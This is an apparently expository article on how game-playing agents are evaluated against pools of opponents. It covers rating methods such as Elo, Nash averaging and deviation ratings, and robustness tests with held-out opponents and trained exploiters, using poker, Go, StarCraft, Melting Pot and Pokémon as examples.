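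Adding Axelrod's original entrants partly tests how the trained strategies do against opponents from outside their training. When Knight and colleagues added them, the library's top-ranked strategy, a lookup table tuned by an evolutionary algorithm, stayed in first place. But the original entrants made up less than a quarter of the field, and the library already contained versions of some of them. The lookup table has also lost its lead to a strategy from elsewhere. *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021) reports that an entry called prof352 has a median score of 2.897 points a round in the library's tournament, compared with 2.878 for the lookup table.

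In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 45,686 tournaments with selections from 195 strategies, so that their results would not depend on one set of entrants. Some tournaments had noise, and some had an uncertain ending. Knight and colleagues summarise the resulting advice: be a little envious, be nice if there is no noise or the game is long, return both cooperation and defection, feel free to be clever, and adapt to how cooperative the other entrants are.

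### Which properties survive a change of pool

Reciprocity has the best record. Axelrod's advice and the advice from the large collection of tournaments both include it, and even Binmore accepts that a successful strategy must retaliate when there are only two players. Programs that were slow to retaliate, such as Tit for Two Tats, were safe only while no other entrant tried to exploit them. Reciprocity can still lose to plain defection if enough of the other players cooperate unconditionally, as in the small tournament above.

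Nice strategies do well when many other entrants are nice, matches are long and moves are carried out as intended, as was the case in Axelrod's tournaments. The best amount of forgiveness varies much more. A more forgiving strategy would have won the first tournament, but extra forgiveness was a disadvantage in the second. Grim, which never forgives, did very well in Linster's simulation, though some generosity becomes useful again when there is noise.

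Axelrod's advice against envy and cleverness has not held up. The leading strategies in the 272-strategy pool cooperate with each other but exploit weaker opponents, which Tit for Tat cannot do. In the noisy version of the second tournament, the winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with 65% for the field on average and 70% for Tit for Tat. Borufsen's program checks every 25 rounds whether its partner seems random or hostile, and it can break out of a run of retaliation. These precautions helped little against Axelrod's mostly cooperative entrants, but they helped the program finish ahead of Tit for Tat in the noisy tournament and in the largest pool.

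## How scores are combined over a pool of opponents

Axelrod ranked his entrants by their average score, and the order could change when the set of entrants did. A benchmark with a fixed pool gives every agent the same opponents, but its designers still have to combine the results into one number. They usually use the agent's average result over the pool, its worst result against any opponent, or a fitted rating such as Elo. The same agents can rank differently under these measures, especially when a pool contains several versions of the same opponent.

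### Average, worst case and fitted rating

Suppose agent X wins 90% of its games against bot 1 and 40% against bot 2, while agent Y wins 60% against each. X has the higher average, 65% to 60%. Adding two copies of bot 2 to the pool under new names lowers X's average to (90 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 52.5% and leaves Y's at 60%. Y now ranks first, although neither agent has changed and the pool contains no new strategy.

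| Measure | X, two bots | Y, two bots | X, with the copies | Y, with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 65% | 60% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Lowest win rate | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Elo, if every bot is rated 0 | 108 | 70 | 17 | 70 |

The average is a sensible measure if the pool resembles the opponents the agent will meet later. If three quarters of them play like bot 2, then 52.5% is the better forecast for X. The average can be misleading if the copies are in the pool by accident, and near-copies are hard to spot. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents that average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order.

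Adding copies of a bot to the pool can't change an agent's lowest win rate. However, this measure depends on only one result, so X would gain nothing by winning all its games against bot 1.

Elo ranks agents in the same order as their average score if the bots' ratings are fixed and every agent plays every bot equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a rating fits best when the wins it predicts add up to the wins the agent actually got, so under these conditions an agent with more wins always gets a higher rating. Elo is more useful when agents have played different opponents, because it accounts for how strong those opponents were.

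### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

Lanctot and colleagues use both the average and the worst case in their benchmark for repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their pool has 43 bots, nearly all hand-written. Of these, 25 were contest entries and 18 were simple "seed" bots from Billings's first contest. The result of a 1,000-round match lies between −1,000 and 1,000.

An agent's population return is its average result per match against a bot drawn at random from the pool. Its within-population exploitability is the average amount it loses per match to the bot that does best against it. The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability.

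| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL (trained on the pool) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

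Iocaine Powder won Billings's first contest. It makes several predictions of its opponent's next move, builds several replies to each, and uses whichever reply has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second contest, adds more predictors to the same design. PhasenBott switches between a fixed set of policies, using whichever currently scores best.

PhasenBott earns 31 more points a match than Chinchilla, but it loses almost 112 points a match to one bot in the pool. Chinchilla has the higher aggregate score because return and exploitability are weighted equally. PhasenBott would be ahead if exploitability had less than about 0.47 times its present weight. Lanctot and colleagues chose equal weights as a simple starting point and say that other purposes may call for different ones.

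PopRL and Iocaine Powder are so close that measurement error could determine their order. Uniform random play has a true exploitability of 0 but a measured exploitability of 9.31, partly because the measure is the largest of 43 noisy averages. RandBot, the pool's own uniform player, has a measured exploitability of only 1.2. The bots' figures come from 1,000 matches per pairing, while those for the simplest learning agents average only the 50 latest evaluations. If PopRL's 10.98 is too high by a similar amount, PopRL may belong above Iocaine Powder.

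A more serious problem is that PopRL trained against the same 43 bots it was scored against. In each training match it faced either a random bot from the pool or another learner of the same kind, and it learned to identify which opponent it was facing. Playing the other learner was meant to keep it from becoming easy to exploit, much as the restricted Nash response does in poker. A simpler learner that trained on the whole pool reached a return of 220, but one that trained on 33 bots averaged 120 to 130 against the other ten. PopRL would therefore probably score well below its 258 against unfamiliar bots of the same kind.

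Chinchilla had no training on the game. In each round it read the history of the match and predicted the opponent's next move, and the agent played the move that would beat it. A 400-million-parameter version had an aggregate score of −212.9, so model size made a large difference.

A bot would usually lose by more to the strongest possible opponent than to any opponent in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learners separately against each bot and recorded the most that any of them won. This maximum averaged 420.3 points a match over the 43 bots, while the best opponent in the pool for each bot won an average of 316.1, or 75.2% as much. Using the pool takes much less computation than training new opponents, and for most bots the best opponent in the pool won at least half as much as the best learner.

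The percentage could be far lower for other kinds of agent. Chinchilla chooses its moves deterministically from the match history, so an opponent running a copy of the model could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. No bot in the pool does this, so the measured exploitability is only 45.80.

Adding copies of a bot to the pool affects the ranking most when the leading programs get different results against that bot. A second copy of the bot that always plays rock would add about 16 points to the return of Greenberg, the contest champion, and 17 to PhasenBott's, if both win nearly every round against it, so their order would stay the same. Greenberg outscores only five other bots against every opponent in the pool. Each of the remaining 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent. If a bot does strictly better than Greenberg against some opponent, enough copies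 of that opponent would put it ahead of Greenberg.

### Seven opponents in StarCraft II

A pool can also combine a scripted bot with trained agents, as in the seven-opponent StarCraft II test by Mathieu and colleagues. They set the built-in bot's Elo rating at 1,000 and report each agent's Elo rating and robustness. They define robustness as one minus the lowest win rate against any opponent in the pool, but the published values must be the lowest win rate, because the final version of AlphaStar, which is far stronger than the whole pool, has a robustness of 100%.

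| Agent | Wins against the built-in bot | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with tree search | 95% | 1578 | 50% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | 97% | 1563 | 43% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 1548 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned behavior cloning | 95% | 1485 | 36% |
| MuZero Supervised | 92% | 1425 | 30% |
| Behavior cloning | 88% | 1380 | 25% |
| Built-in bot | 50% | 1000 | 3% |

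Offline Actor-Critic is third by Elo but would rank first if agents were tested only against the built-in bot. The top agent by Elo would tie with fine-tuned behavior cloning, since both have a 95% win rate against the bot. Their Elo ratings are 93 points apart, which corresponds to the top agent winning about 63% of the games between them. Playing against trained opponents separates agents that all beat the bot in nearly every game.

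But results against the six trained opponents are not independent. These opponents share one basic network design and learned from the same recorded human games, and three use closely related versions of behavior cloning, which copies what human players did. An agent that found a weakness they share would score better against six of the seven opponents. The top agent's 50% is presumably its result against itself, so no member of the pool could have scored higher on that measure.

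### What Elo loses in cyclic games

Rearranging the Elo formula shows why it can't represent a cycle. If p_ij is the probability that player i beats player j, and r_i and r_j are their ratings, then

log₁₀(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = (r_i − r_j) / 400

For any three players, the rating differences from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, so the left-hand sides must too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, then each left-hand side is about 0.95 and the total is 2.86, so no set of ratings can fit. The best Elo fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts 50% for every match.

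Elo can fail to predict win rates even when the players have a clear order. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, but the true figure could be 60%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) covers both kinds of failure and proposes a more flexible set of scores, which can be harder to read as a ranking when the game has cycles.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, seven of which were versions of AlphaGo. They found that two of the AlphaGo versions, one using a value network and the other a policy network, formed a cycle with an older program called Zen.

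| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a multidimensional version of Elo that gives each player two extra numbers, c₁ and c₂, and adds c₁(i)·c₂(j) − c₂(i)·c₁(j) to the rating difference between players i and j. This term changes sign when the players are swapped, and it can be positive for every winner in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

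In a cyclic game, copies of one player can also change the Elo ratings of the others. In the three-player example with 90% win rates, Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of C. They report that A's rating falls from 0 to −63 and B's rises to 63, because A usually loses to C and B usually beats C. (Solving for the best fit gives about −72 and 72.) From the reported gap of 126 points, Elo predicts that B beats A about two times in three, but A actually wins 90% of their games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the extra numbers in multidimensional Elo improve its predictions but don't prevent this kind of manipulation.

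Uneven matching can change Elo ratings even if nobody adds copies of a player to the pool. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings still settle around a single set of values when a game has cycles. But in such games, Elo's long-run behavior depends on how likely each pair is to be matched. For example, a player that always plays rock will settle at a high rating if it mostly faces players that choose scissors.

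Even a single reference opponent's measured strength can depend on which player it is tested against. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, trained an agent to play Connect Four by self-play and saved it after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. Each later version consistently beat the earlier ones. They also measured how many simulations Monte Carlo tree search needed to win 80% of its games against each version. The earliest version was the hardest to beat by this measure, requiring 95 simulations, compared with 79 for each of the others.

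Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the earliest version's more random play disrupted the search program's shallow plans. Their training method relies on tree search, so they labelled the 200,000-game version "strong" and the 600,000-game version "weak", even though the "weak" version wins when the two play each other. The labels make sense for that experiment but would be misleading as general descriptions of strength. The gap between 79 and 95 simulations is fairly small, and it may not hold for search programs that look much further ahead.

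### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a way to choose the weight of each opponent from the results themselves. Imagine that one coach picks an agent and a rival coach picks a bot. The first wants the agent's win rate to be high, and the second wants it to be low. Let S_ij be agent i's win rate against bot j. If the coaches pick agent i with probability p_i and bot j with probability q_j, the average win rate is

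Σ_i Σ_j p_i · S_ij · q_j

This is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium. If q* gives the rival coach's probabilities in that equilibrium, then

Nash average of agent i = Σ_j S_ij · q*_j

The Nash average is an average over the pool in which a bot has weight only if a player trying to minimize the agents' scores would choose it against the best selection of agents. A very easy bot usually gets no weight. If this selection game has several equilibria, the method uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads the probabilities most evenly.

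When the agents play each other, both coaches choose from the same list. The payoff is A_ij, the natural logarithm of the odds that agent i beats agent j. In the cycle with 90% win rates, the favored agent in each pair has a payoff of ln 9, or about 2.2, and the other has −2.2. The only equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, so all three have a Nash average of 0.

With a second copy of C, the new equilibrium gives A and B one third each and the two copies one sixth each. A's Nash average is

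2.2 × 1/3 − 2.2 × 1/6 − 2.2 × 1/6 = 0

B's is also 0, by the same calculation with the signs reversed. A plain average of the log-odds would give A −0.55 and B 0.55.

Adding copies of an agent to the pool can't change any agent's Nash average if the original game has only one equilibrium. A copy gets the same results as the original, so a coach who divides the original's weight among the copies, in any proportions, gets the same payoff as before. Adding the copies' weights back together therefore turns any equilibrium of the larger game into an equilibrium of the original one.

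The guarantee is weaker when there are several equilibria, as the example of X and Y shows. The first coach should always pick Y, which wins 60% against either bot. The rival coach can give bot 1 any weight w up to 40%, because X's average, 40 + 50w percent, then doesn't exceed Y's 60%. The most even weighting in this range puts 40% on bot 1, which gives X and Y the same Nash average of 60%.

Adding two copies of bot 2 lets the rival coach spread the weight evenly over all four bots, which leaves bot 1 with 25%. X's Nash average falls to 52.5 while Y's stays at 60, so Y now scores higher instead of tying with X. Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies make no difference, but they show this only for the set of possible equilibria, not for the choice among them.

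In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) identify the same weakness in maximum-entropy selection, which counts each copy as a separate option. They replace the usual measure of evenness with one that treats copies as a single option. With such a measure, bot 1 should keep its 40% weight and X and Y should stay tied.

Nash averaging has other limits that apply even without copies:

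- **It produces many ties.** Every agent that the first coach might pick in equilibrium must have the same Nash average. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found human players tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that programs had not yet surpassed people, but the tie follows partly from how the method works.
- **Small changes in the data can cause large jumps.** Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, there is a cycle and all three tie. If A has the tiny edge, A is simply the best, and B's Nash average drops to the level of an agent that wins 18% of its games. A few lucky games between A and C could decide which of these happens.
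- **A few opponents may decide everything.** As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects, the method can ignore most of the available results, and designers can't give extra weight to a task they consider important.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from its user and works best with a diverse set of agents and tasks. It can remove the effect of duplicates but cannot add a kind of opponent that the pool lacks.

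### Later equilibrium ratings and voting

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma and games with three or more players. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of choices, one for each player. In this equilibrium, no player can gain on average by always making the same choice instead of the one drawn for them.

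If σ(a) is the probability of combination a, and G is a player's payoff, the rating of a choice a′ is

r(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) · [G(a′, the others' choices in a) − G(a)]

The rating of a choice a′ is the average amount that the player would gain by always choosing it. At an equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is 0. Many distributions may be equilibria, and the method narrows them down in stages. It minimizes the largest gain, fixes the choices whose gains can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest until every choice has a rating. A copy of a choice always has the same gain as the original, so it adds nothing new to the calculation.

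In the example of X and Y, the method gives Y a rating of 0 and X a rating of −20, however many copies of bot 2 are in the pool. But the rating compares X with Y using only their results against bot 2, against which X wins 40% and Y 60%. X gets no credit for its much better result against bot 1, just as if the designers had used the lowest win rate.

Marris and colleagues demonstrate deviation ratings on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose points if they make the same move. With an evenly spread population of strategies, the plain average ranks rock first. When most of the population plays close to paper, the plain average ranks scissors first. All the strategies have equal deviation ratings in both cases, because each basic move still beats one of the others and loses to the other.

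The choice of rating also matters if developers use it to decide what to improve. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of models with several separate skills, tested on a fixed set of prompts, and selected each new model by highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most often, since improving at it raised the average fastest. Under equilibrium ratings, they kept a wider range of skills. If a pool contained many similar bots, Elo would likewise reward a game-playing agent for specialising in beating them.

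In an experiment with actual games, the benefit of deviation ratings over plain averages depended on the type of game. Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, the population moved closer to equilibrium under both rating methods. In a game that was not zero-sum, it did so only under deviation ratings. They tested one game of each kind, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

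Another approach, taken from voting theory, ranks the agents by how well they did against each opponent and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Some voting rules give the same result when someone enters extra copies of an agent. Marris and colleagues note that voting methods discard the size of each win, so beating a bot 51% of the time can count as much as beating it 99%.

Protection against copied candidates also doesn't extend to copied voters. In the example, bot 1 votes for X and bot 2 for Y, so the two agents tie. Adding two copies of bot 2 gives Y a three-to-one majority. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that ignoring copies of a task is a very restrictive requirement, because designers may want some tasks to count for more. A repeated opponent may be a mistake or a deliberate weight, depending on why the designers included it, and this can't be determined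 from the match results.

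## Testing with unseen opponents and with opponents trained to win

Designers can hold some opponents back until the final test, or train a new opponent, called an exploiter, specifically to beat the finished agent. Both methods can show what a familiar pool of opponents can't. Results against held-out opponents estimate how well the agent plays against opponents it hasn't faced before, while the exploiter searches for the agent's weaknesses. An agent can do well on one of these tests and fail the other completely.

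### Unfamiliar players in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of about 85 test scenarios for groups of learning agents. Each scenario combines a substrate (the game world and its rules) with a background population (the other players). In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents can practice on the substrate without limit but meet the background population only in the test, so a low score is unlikely to mean that they didn't know the game.

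The agents under test, called focal agents, outnumber the background players in some scenarios (resident mode) and are outnumbered in others (visitor mode). A habit that is harmless in a single visitor can do serious damage when most players share it. For example, one player taking too much of a shared resource may hardly affect the group, but if most players do it, the resource runs out.

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe how designers make the background players. The designers train neural networks to produce simple behaviours by rewarding particular events in the game. For more complex behaviour, they write short Python scripts that choose which learned behaviour to use and when. One bot in the game Clean Up, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning. Many of these reference opponents are therefore partly learned and partly hand-written.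 The designers then watch each bot for 10 to 30 games and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

The 2023 contest used four substrates with 7 to 16 players each. Entrants could study the code of the opponents in the 22 public scenarios, but not in the 51 held-out ones. But for ten days before the final, they could submit agents to 12 of the 51, see their scores and make changes, so they had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. Each team could enter up to three submissions in the final, and only its best counted.

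### The hand-written program that won

Scores in the contest were averages per focal agent, scaled against earlier results. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a re-analysis of the contest, explains that a score above 1 is better than the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above 1, and the winner was a set of four hand-written policies, one for each substrate.

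Trivedi and colleagues attribute this success largely to the way its developers worked. The rules of each game were fairly intuitive, so the developers could watch their program play and correct its mistakes. The program found routes with an ordinary search algorithm and avoided places where opponents could zap it. It could also distinguish focal agents from background players.

That last ability helps explain why the organisers were unhappy with the result. They wanted to measure cooperation, but teams whose own agents scored highly often left the background players with low scores, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background player and then share its territory. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't considered that a programmer might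 write an agent to do so.

Suppose two focal agents and one background player share land worth 30 points. If they divide it equally, each gets 10. If the focal agents remove the background player and split the land, they get 15 each, so their score rises by half. The total is still 30, so a score based on the total wouldn't show the problem either. Reporting the background players' average would show it, because that average falls from 10 to 0. Trivedi and colleagues recommend studying this figure in future contests.

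Withholding test opponents stops entrants from memorising them but not from exploiting the scoring rule. Averaging scores over substrates also hid how uneven the top two teams were, as they did extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others. The winner had the lowest estimated ability at the prisoner's dilemma of the eight teams that the organisers analysed in detail. The organisers also suspect that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

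### Concordia and language-model agents

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings, which include haggling, collective action by workers and agreeing on which pub to visit. Players write what they want to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens.

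Entrants submitted only the code around the language model, such as its memory and the way it processes observations, so teams with more money could not win by using a stronger model. The background players followed recognisable human patterns, including naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others did. The designers chose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone, partly so that they could score cooperation directly.

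The final test used new scenarios, so both the situation and the other players could be unfamiliar. This is closer to how people might use such agents, but it makes failures harder to diagnose than in Melting Pot, where the agents already know the game. An agent that fails to reach a deal may have misjudged its partner or misunderstood the situation.

Smith and colleagues report that some agents had moderate success in negotiation but that agents struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The agents date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. The contest ranked entries by Elo on the new scenarios, and the top five then played one another to decide the winner. In that round the finalists were each other's reference opponents, much like Axelrod's entrants.

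### When an unseen opponent is really new

An opponent that was absent from training can still play almost exactly like one that was included. *SLICR*, which presents a method for training agents to adapt to different opponents, lists its opponents in enough detail to check for this. The table gives the method's median results over ten training runs. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, IPPO and MAPPO are learning algorithms that produced the opposing teams, and the football scores are goals in 100 attempts.

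| Test | Opponents in training | Unseen opponents | Score, seen | Score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 5 VDN or QMIX teams | 5 QTRAN teams | 99% | 89% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 5 VDN or QMIX teams | 5 QTRAN teams | 100% | 86% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 2 VDN teams, built-in AI at level 8 | 2 QMIX teams, built-in AI at level 10 | 98% | 98% |
| Football, defenders behind the attacker | 10 IPPO teams, three tactics | 10 MAPPO teams, 7 with the same tactics | 47 | 37 |
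| Football, two defenders in front | 10 IPPO teams, three tactics | 10 MAPPO teams, 7 with the same tactics | 40 | 44 |

The win rate fell by 10 and 14 points when every unseen team came from a new algorithm, but it didn't fall when three of the five unseen opponents were the built-in AI at a higher difficulty level. Michalski and colleagues had found that changing this level made no difference in the original SMAC. Changing it may matter in SLICR's modified version, but the same AI at a higher level is still a doubtful example of a new strategy. In one of SLICR's predator-and-prey tests, the unseen teams were just new combinations of individual strategies from training.

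In the last football test, the agent scored more goals against the unseen teams than against the familiar ones, perhaps because the unseen teams defended less well. The gap between scores against familiar and unseen opponents depends on how strong the new opponents are as well as how different they are, so a small gap doesn't prove that an agent generalises.

One way to separate the two is to train another agent on the new opponent. If b(β) is a best response to the old opponent β, and b(β′) is a best response to the new opponent β′, then

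cost of unfamiliarity = u(b(β′), β′) − u(b(β), β′)

An agent trained against one opponent may score lower against a new opponent than if it had trained against the new one. In rock-paper-scissors, one bot might play scissors 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, with both splitting the rest evenly. Rock is the best response to both, so an agent trained on the first bot loses nothing against the second, which makes the second a poor held-out test. Against a bot that plays paper 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, rock averages −0.4 and scissors averages 0.4, so the same agent scores 0.8 less per game than it could have.

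Larger games require approximate best responses, so the estimate will be rougher, but it is better evidence of novelty than an opponent's name.

A hard test with unseen opponents can also show a larger gap between methods than a test with familiar ones. In the battle of stalkers against zealots, *SLICR* reports that its method won nearly every game against familiar teams and about 90% against unseen ones. LIAM, an older method that also tries to infer what the opponent is doing, won about 40% against familiar teams and hardly any against unseen ones.

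### How to train an exploiter

Held-out opponents show how an agent does against whatever its designers thought to include. To look for a weakness that nobody thought of, researchers can train an opponent against the agent itself:

1. They freeze the agent, so that it no longer learns and its settings stay the same.
2. They treat the frozen agent as part of the exploiter's environment.
3. They choose a starting policy for the exploiter. A random one may lose every game and so learn nothing. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, start from a policy that imitates human players.
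4. They train the exploiter by reinforcement learning, search or both, and reward it only for its results against this agent.
5. They select the best version and measure its results in new games.

The narrow specialisation that makes a benchmark score misleading is exactly what the researchers want here.

Let β̂ be the exploiter that training produces. No opponent can hold agent π to a lower payoff than the true best response b(π), so u(π, β̂) is at least u(π, b(π)). It follows that

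v* − u(π, β̂) ≤ exploitability(π)

The left-hand side is the exploiter's actual gain, which is only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose the game is symmetric and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the game's value is 0.5. If the exploiter wins 80% of games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3, and an exploiter trained for longer might win 95%. If the exploiter wins only 45%, the bound is −0.05, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative.

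A successful exploiter therefore proves that a weakness exists, while an unsuccessful one may just have trained badly. For the same reason, if one agent's exploiter wins 60% and another's wins 80%, the first agent is not necessarily safer. (The bound also applies to the exploiter's true win rate. If researchers train many exploiters and report the luckiest result without playing new games, the estimate can be too high.)

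### Poker programs that win matches and lose to a best response

In limit hold'em, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the best response exactly. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues did so in 2011, and their results differed from the competition's. PULPO, the bankroll winner, was far more exploitable than the safest entrants.

The same research revealed a kind of overfitting that no match had shown. Poker programs of the time usually approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical. As a program came closer to equilibrium in the simplified game, its exploitability in the real game could fall and then rise.

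No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a substitute called local best response, which needs much less computation. It tracks the probability of each hand the bot might hold. Each time the bot acts, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the bot would act that way with it. It then chooses its own action, assuming that both players will only check or call from then on.

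For example, suppose the pot has 10 chips and the method expects to win 40% of the time if it checks. Checking is then worth 4 chips. Suppose that the bot would fold to a bet of 10 chips 60% of the time, and that the method would win 30% of the time after a call. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips

so the method bets. It looks only one action ahead and ignores most of what could happen later, so a true best response would win at least as much.

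Even this short-sighted player beat strong competition programs by very large margins. The table gives its best results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| A player who folds every hand | 750 |

Each program lost more than four times as much as a player who always folds, but that doesn't make always folding a better strategy. It loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand to any opponent who notices, while these programs were hard to beat for opponents who couldn't calculate which cards the programs were likely to hold.

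Local best response failed to beat DeepStack, a program that Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that beat professional players. This is encouraging, since the same method had beaten earlier programs by large margins, but it leaves DeepStack's true exploitability unknown.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. Their exploiter won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet the exploiter is a poor Go player, and Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* that amateurs easily defeat it.

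KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, and no one would have guessed from a test against human players that KataGo could lose to such a weak opponent.

An early version of the attack exploited the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing while stones that human players would regard as dead still counted on the board. Many Go players considered this a technicality. The later attack doesn't rely on it. Instead, it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to prevent the ring's capture. A human expert learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

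In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo whose developers had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design caused the vulnerability.

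Some of these defences worked against the earlier attacks, but new exploiters beat all three programs, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples but not the general danger.

An exploiter that is saved and reused becomes another fixed reference opponent. Once developers have trained an agent against it, the agent's wins over it are no longer good evidence that the weakness has gone. A fair test of a defence requires a new exploiter, trained after the defence is complete.

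### Pokémon agents under several tests

Angliss and colleagues apply most of these tests to the same agents. Their benchmark uses the official competitive form of Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six creatures and chooses four for the battle. There are about 10^139 possible teams, and a good strategy for one may be bad for another. The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and took the highest-rated agent from each.

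When the agents used a team they had all trained with, the one-team agent beat the 30-team agent in 92 of 100 games. With four new teams, the 30-team agent won 67 to 33. Training with more teams therefore made the agent weaker with familiar teams but stronger with unfamiliar ones. The benefit may stop growing as teams are added, since the 10-team agent beat the 30-team agent 55 to 45 with the new teams, but luck could easily explain a gap that small.

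Among the one-team agents, testing only against a scripted bot would have ranked a fairly capable agent level with random play. An agent trained by double oracle, a method that repeatedly adds new opponents to a pool, lost all 100 of its games against the bot, while a random player won one of its 100. But the double-oracle agent beat the random player 96 to 4. It also won 62 to 38 against an agent trained against its own past versions, and that agent beat the scripted bot 60 to 40.

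The strongest one-team agent won all five games against an intermediate human player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Angliss and colleagues then trained opponents, called exploiters, to beat the agents. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four agents.

These results are compatible because the human players met the agent only a few times, while the exploiters had a great deal of practice against it. The human players reported that strong players could also adapt and beat the agent after enough games in a row.

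The exploiters' results also don't show which agent is the most robust, because all four agents have nearly the maximum measured exploitability even though they differ greatly in skill. Comparing how much training each exploiter needed might distinguish them. For agents with several teams, the measure uses the worst pairing of teams, so some of the exploiter's success could come from a favourable match-up.

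### Searching for positions instead of opponents

An agent's weaknesses may also appear only in certain situations. Samvelyan and colleagues developed MADRID, a method that keeps a collection of fairly ordinary opponents and searches for starting positions in which the agent does badly against them. They tested it on TiZero, a football-playing agent that had trained for 45 days and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin.

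The opponents were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three built-in bots, set to easy, medium and hard. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by the area the ball is in. It repeatedly picks a position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the new position if it is worse for TiZero than the one already stored for that area and opponent.

To decide which position is worse, MADRID estimates TiZero's regret. Let V(A, B) be 1 if A scores first against B, −1 if B scores first and 0 if nobody scores in the short time available. For a reference policy R and TiZero T,

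estimated regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

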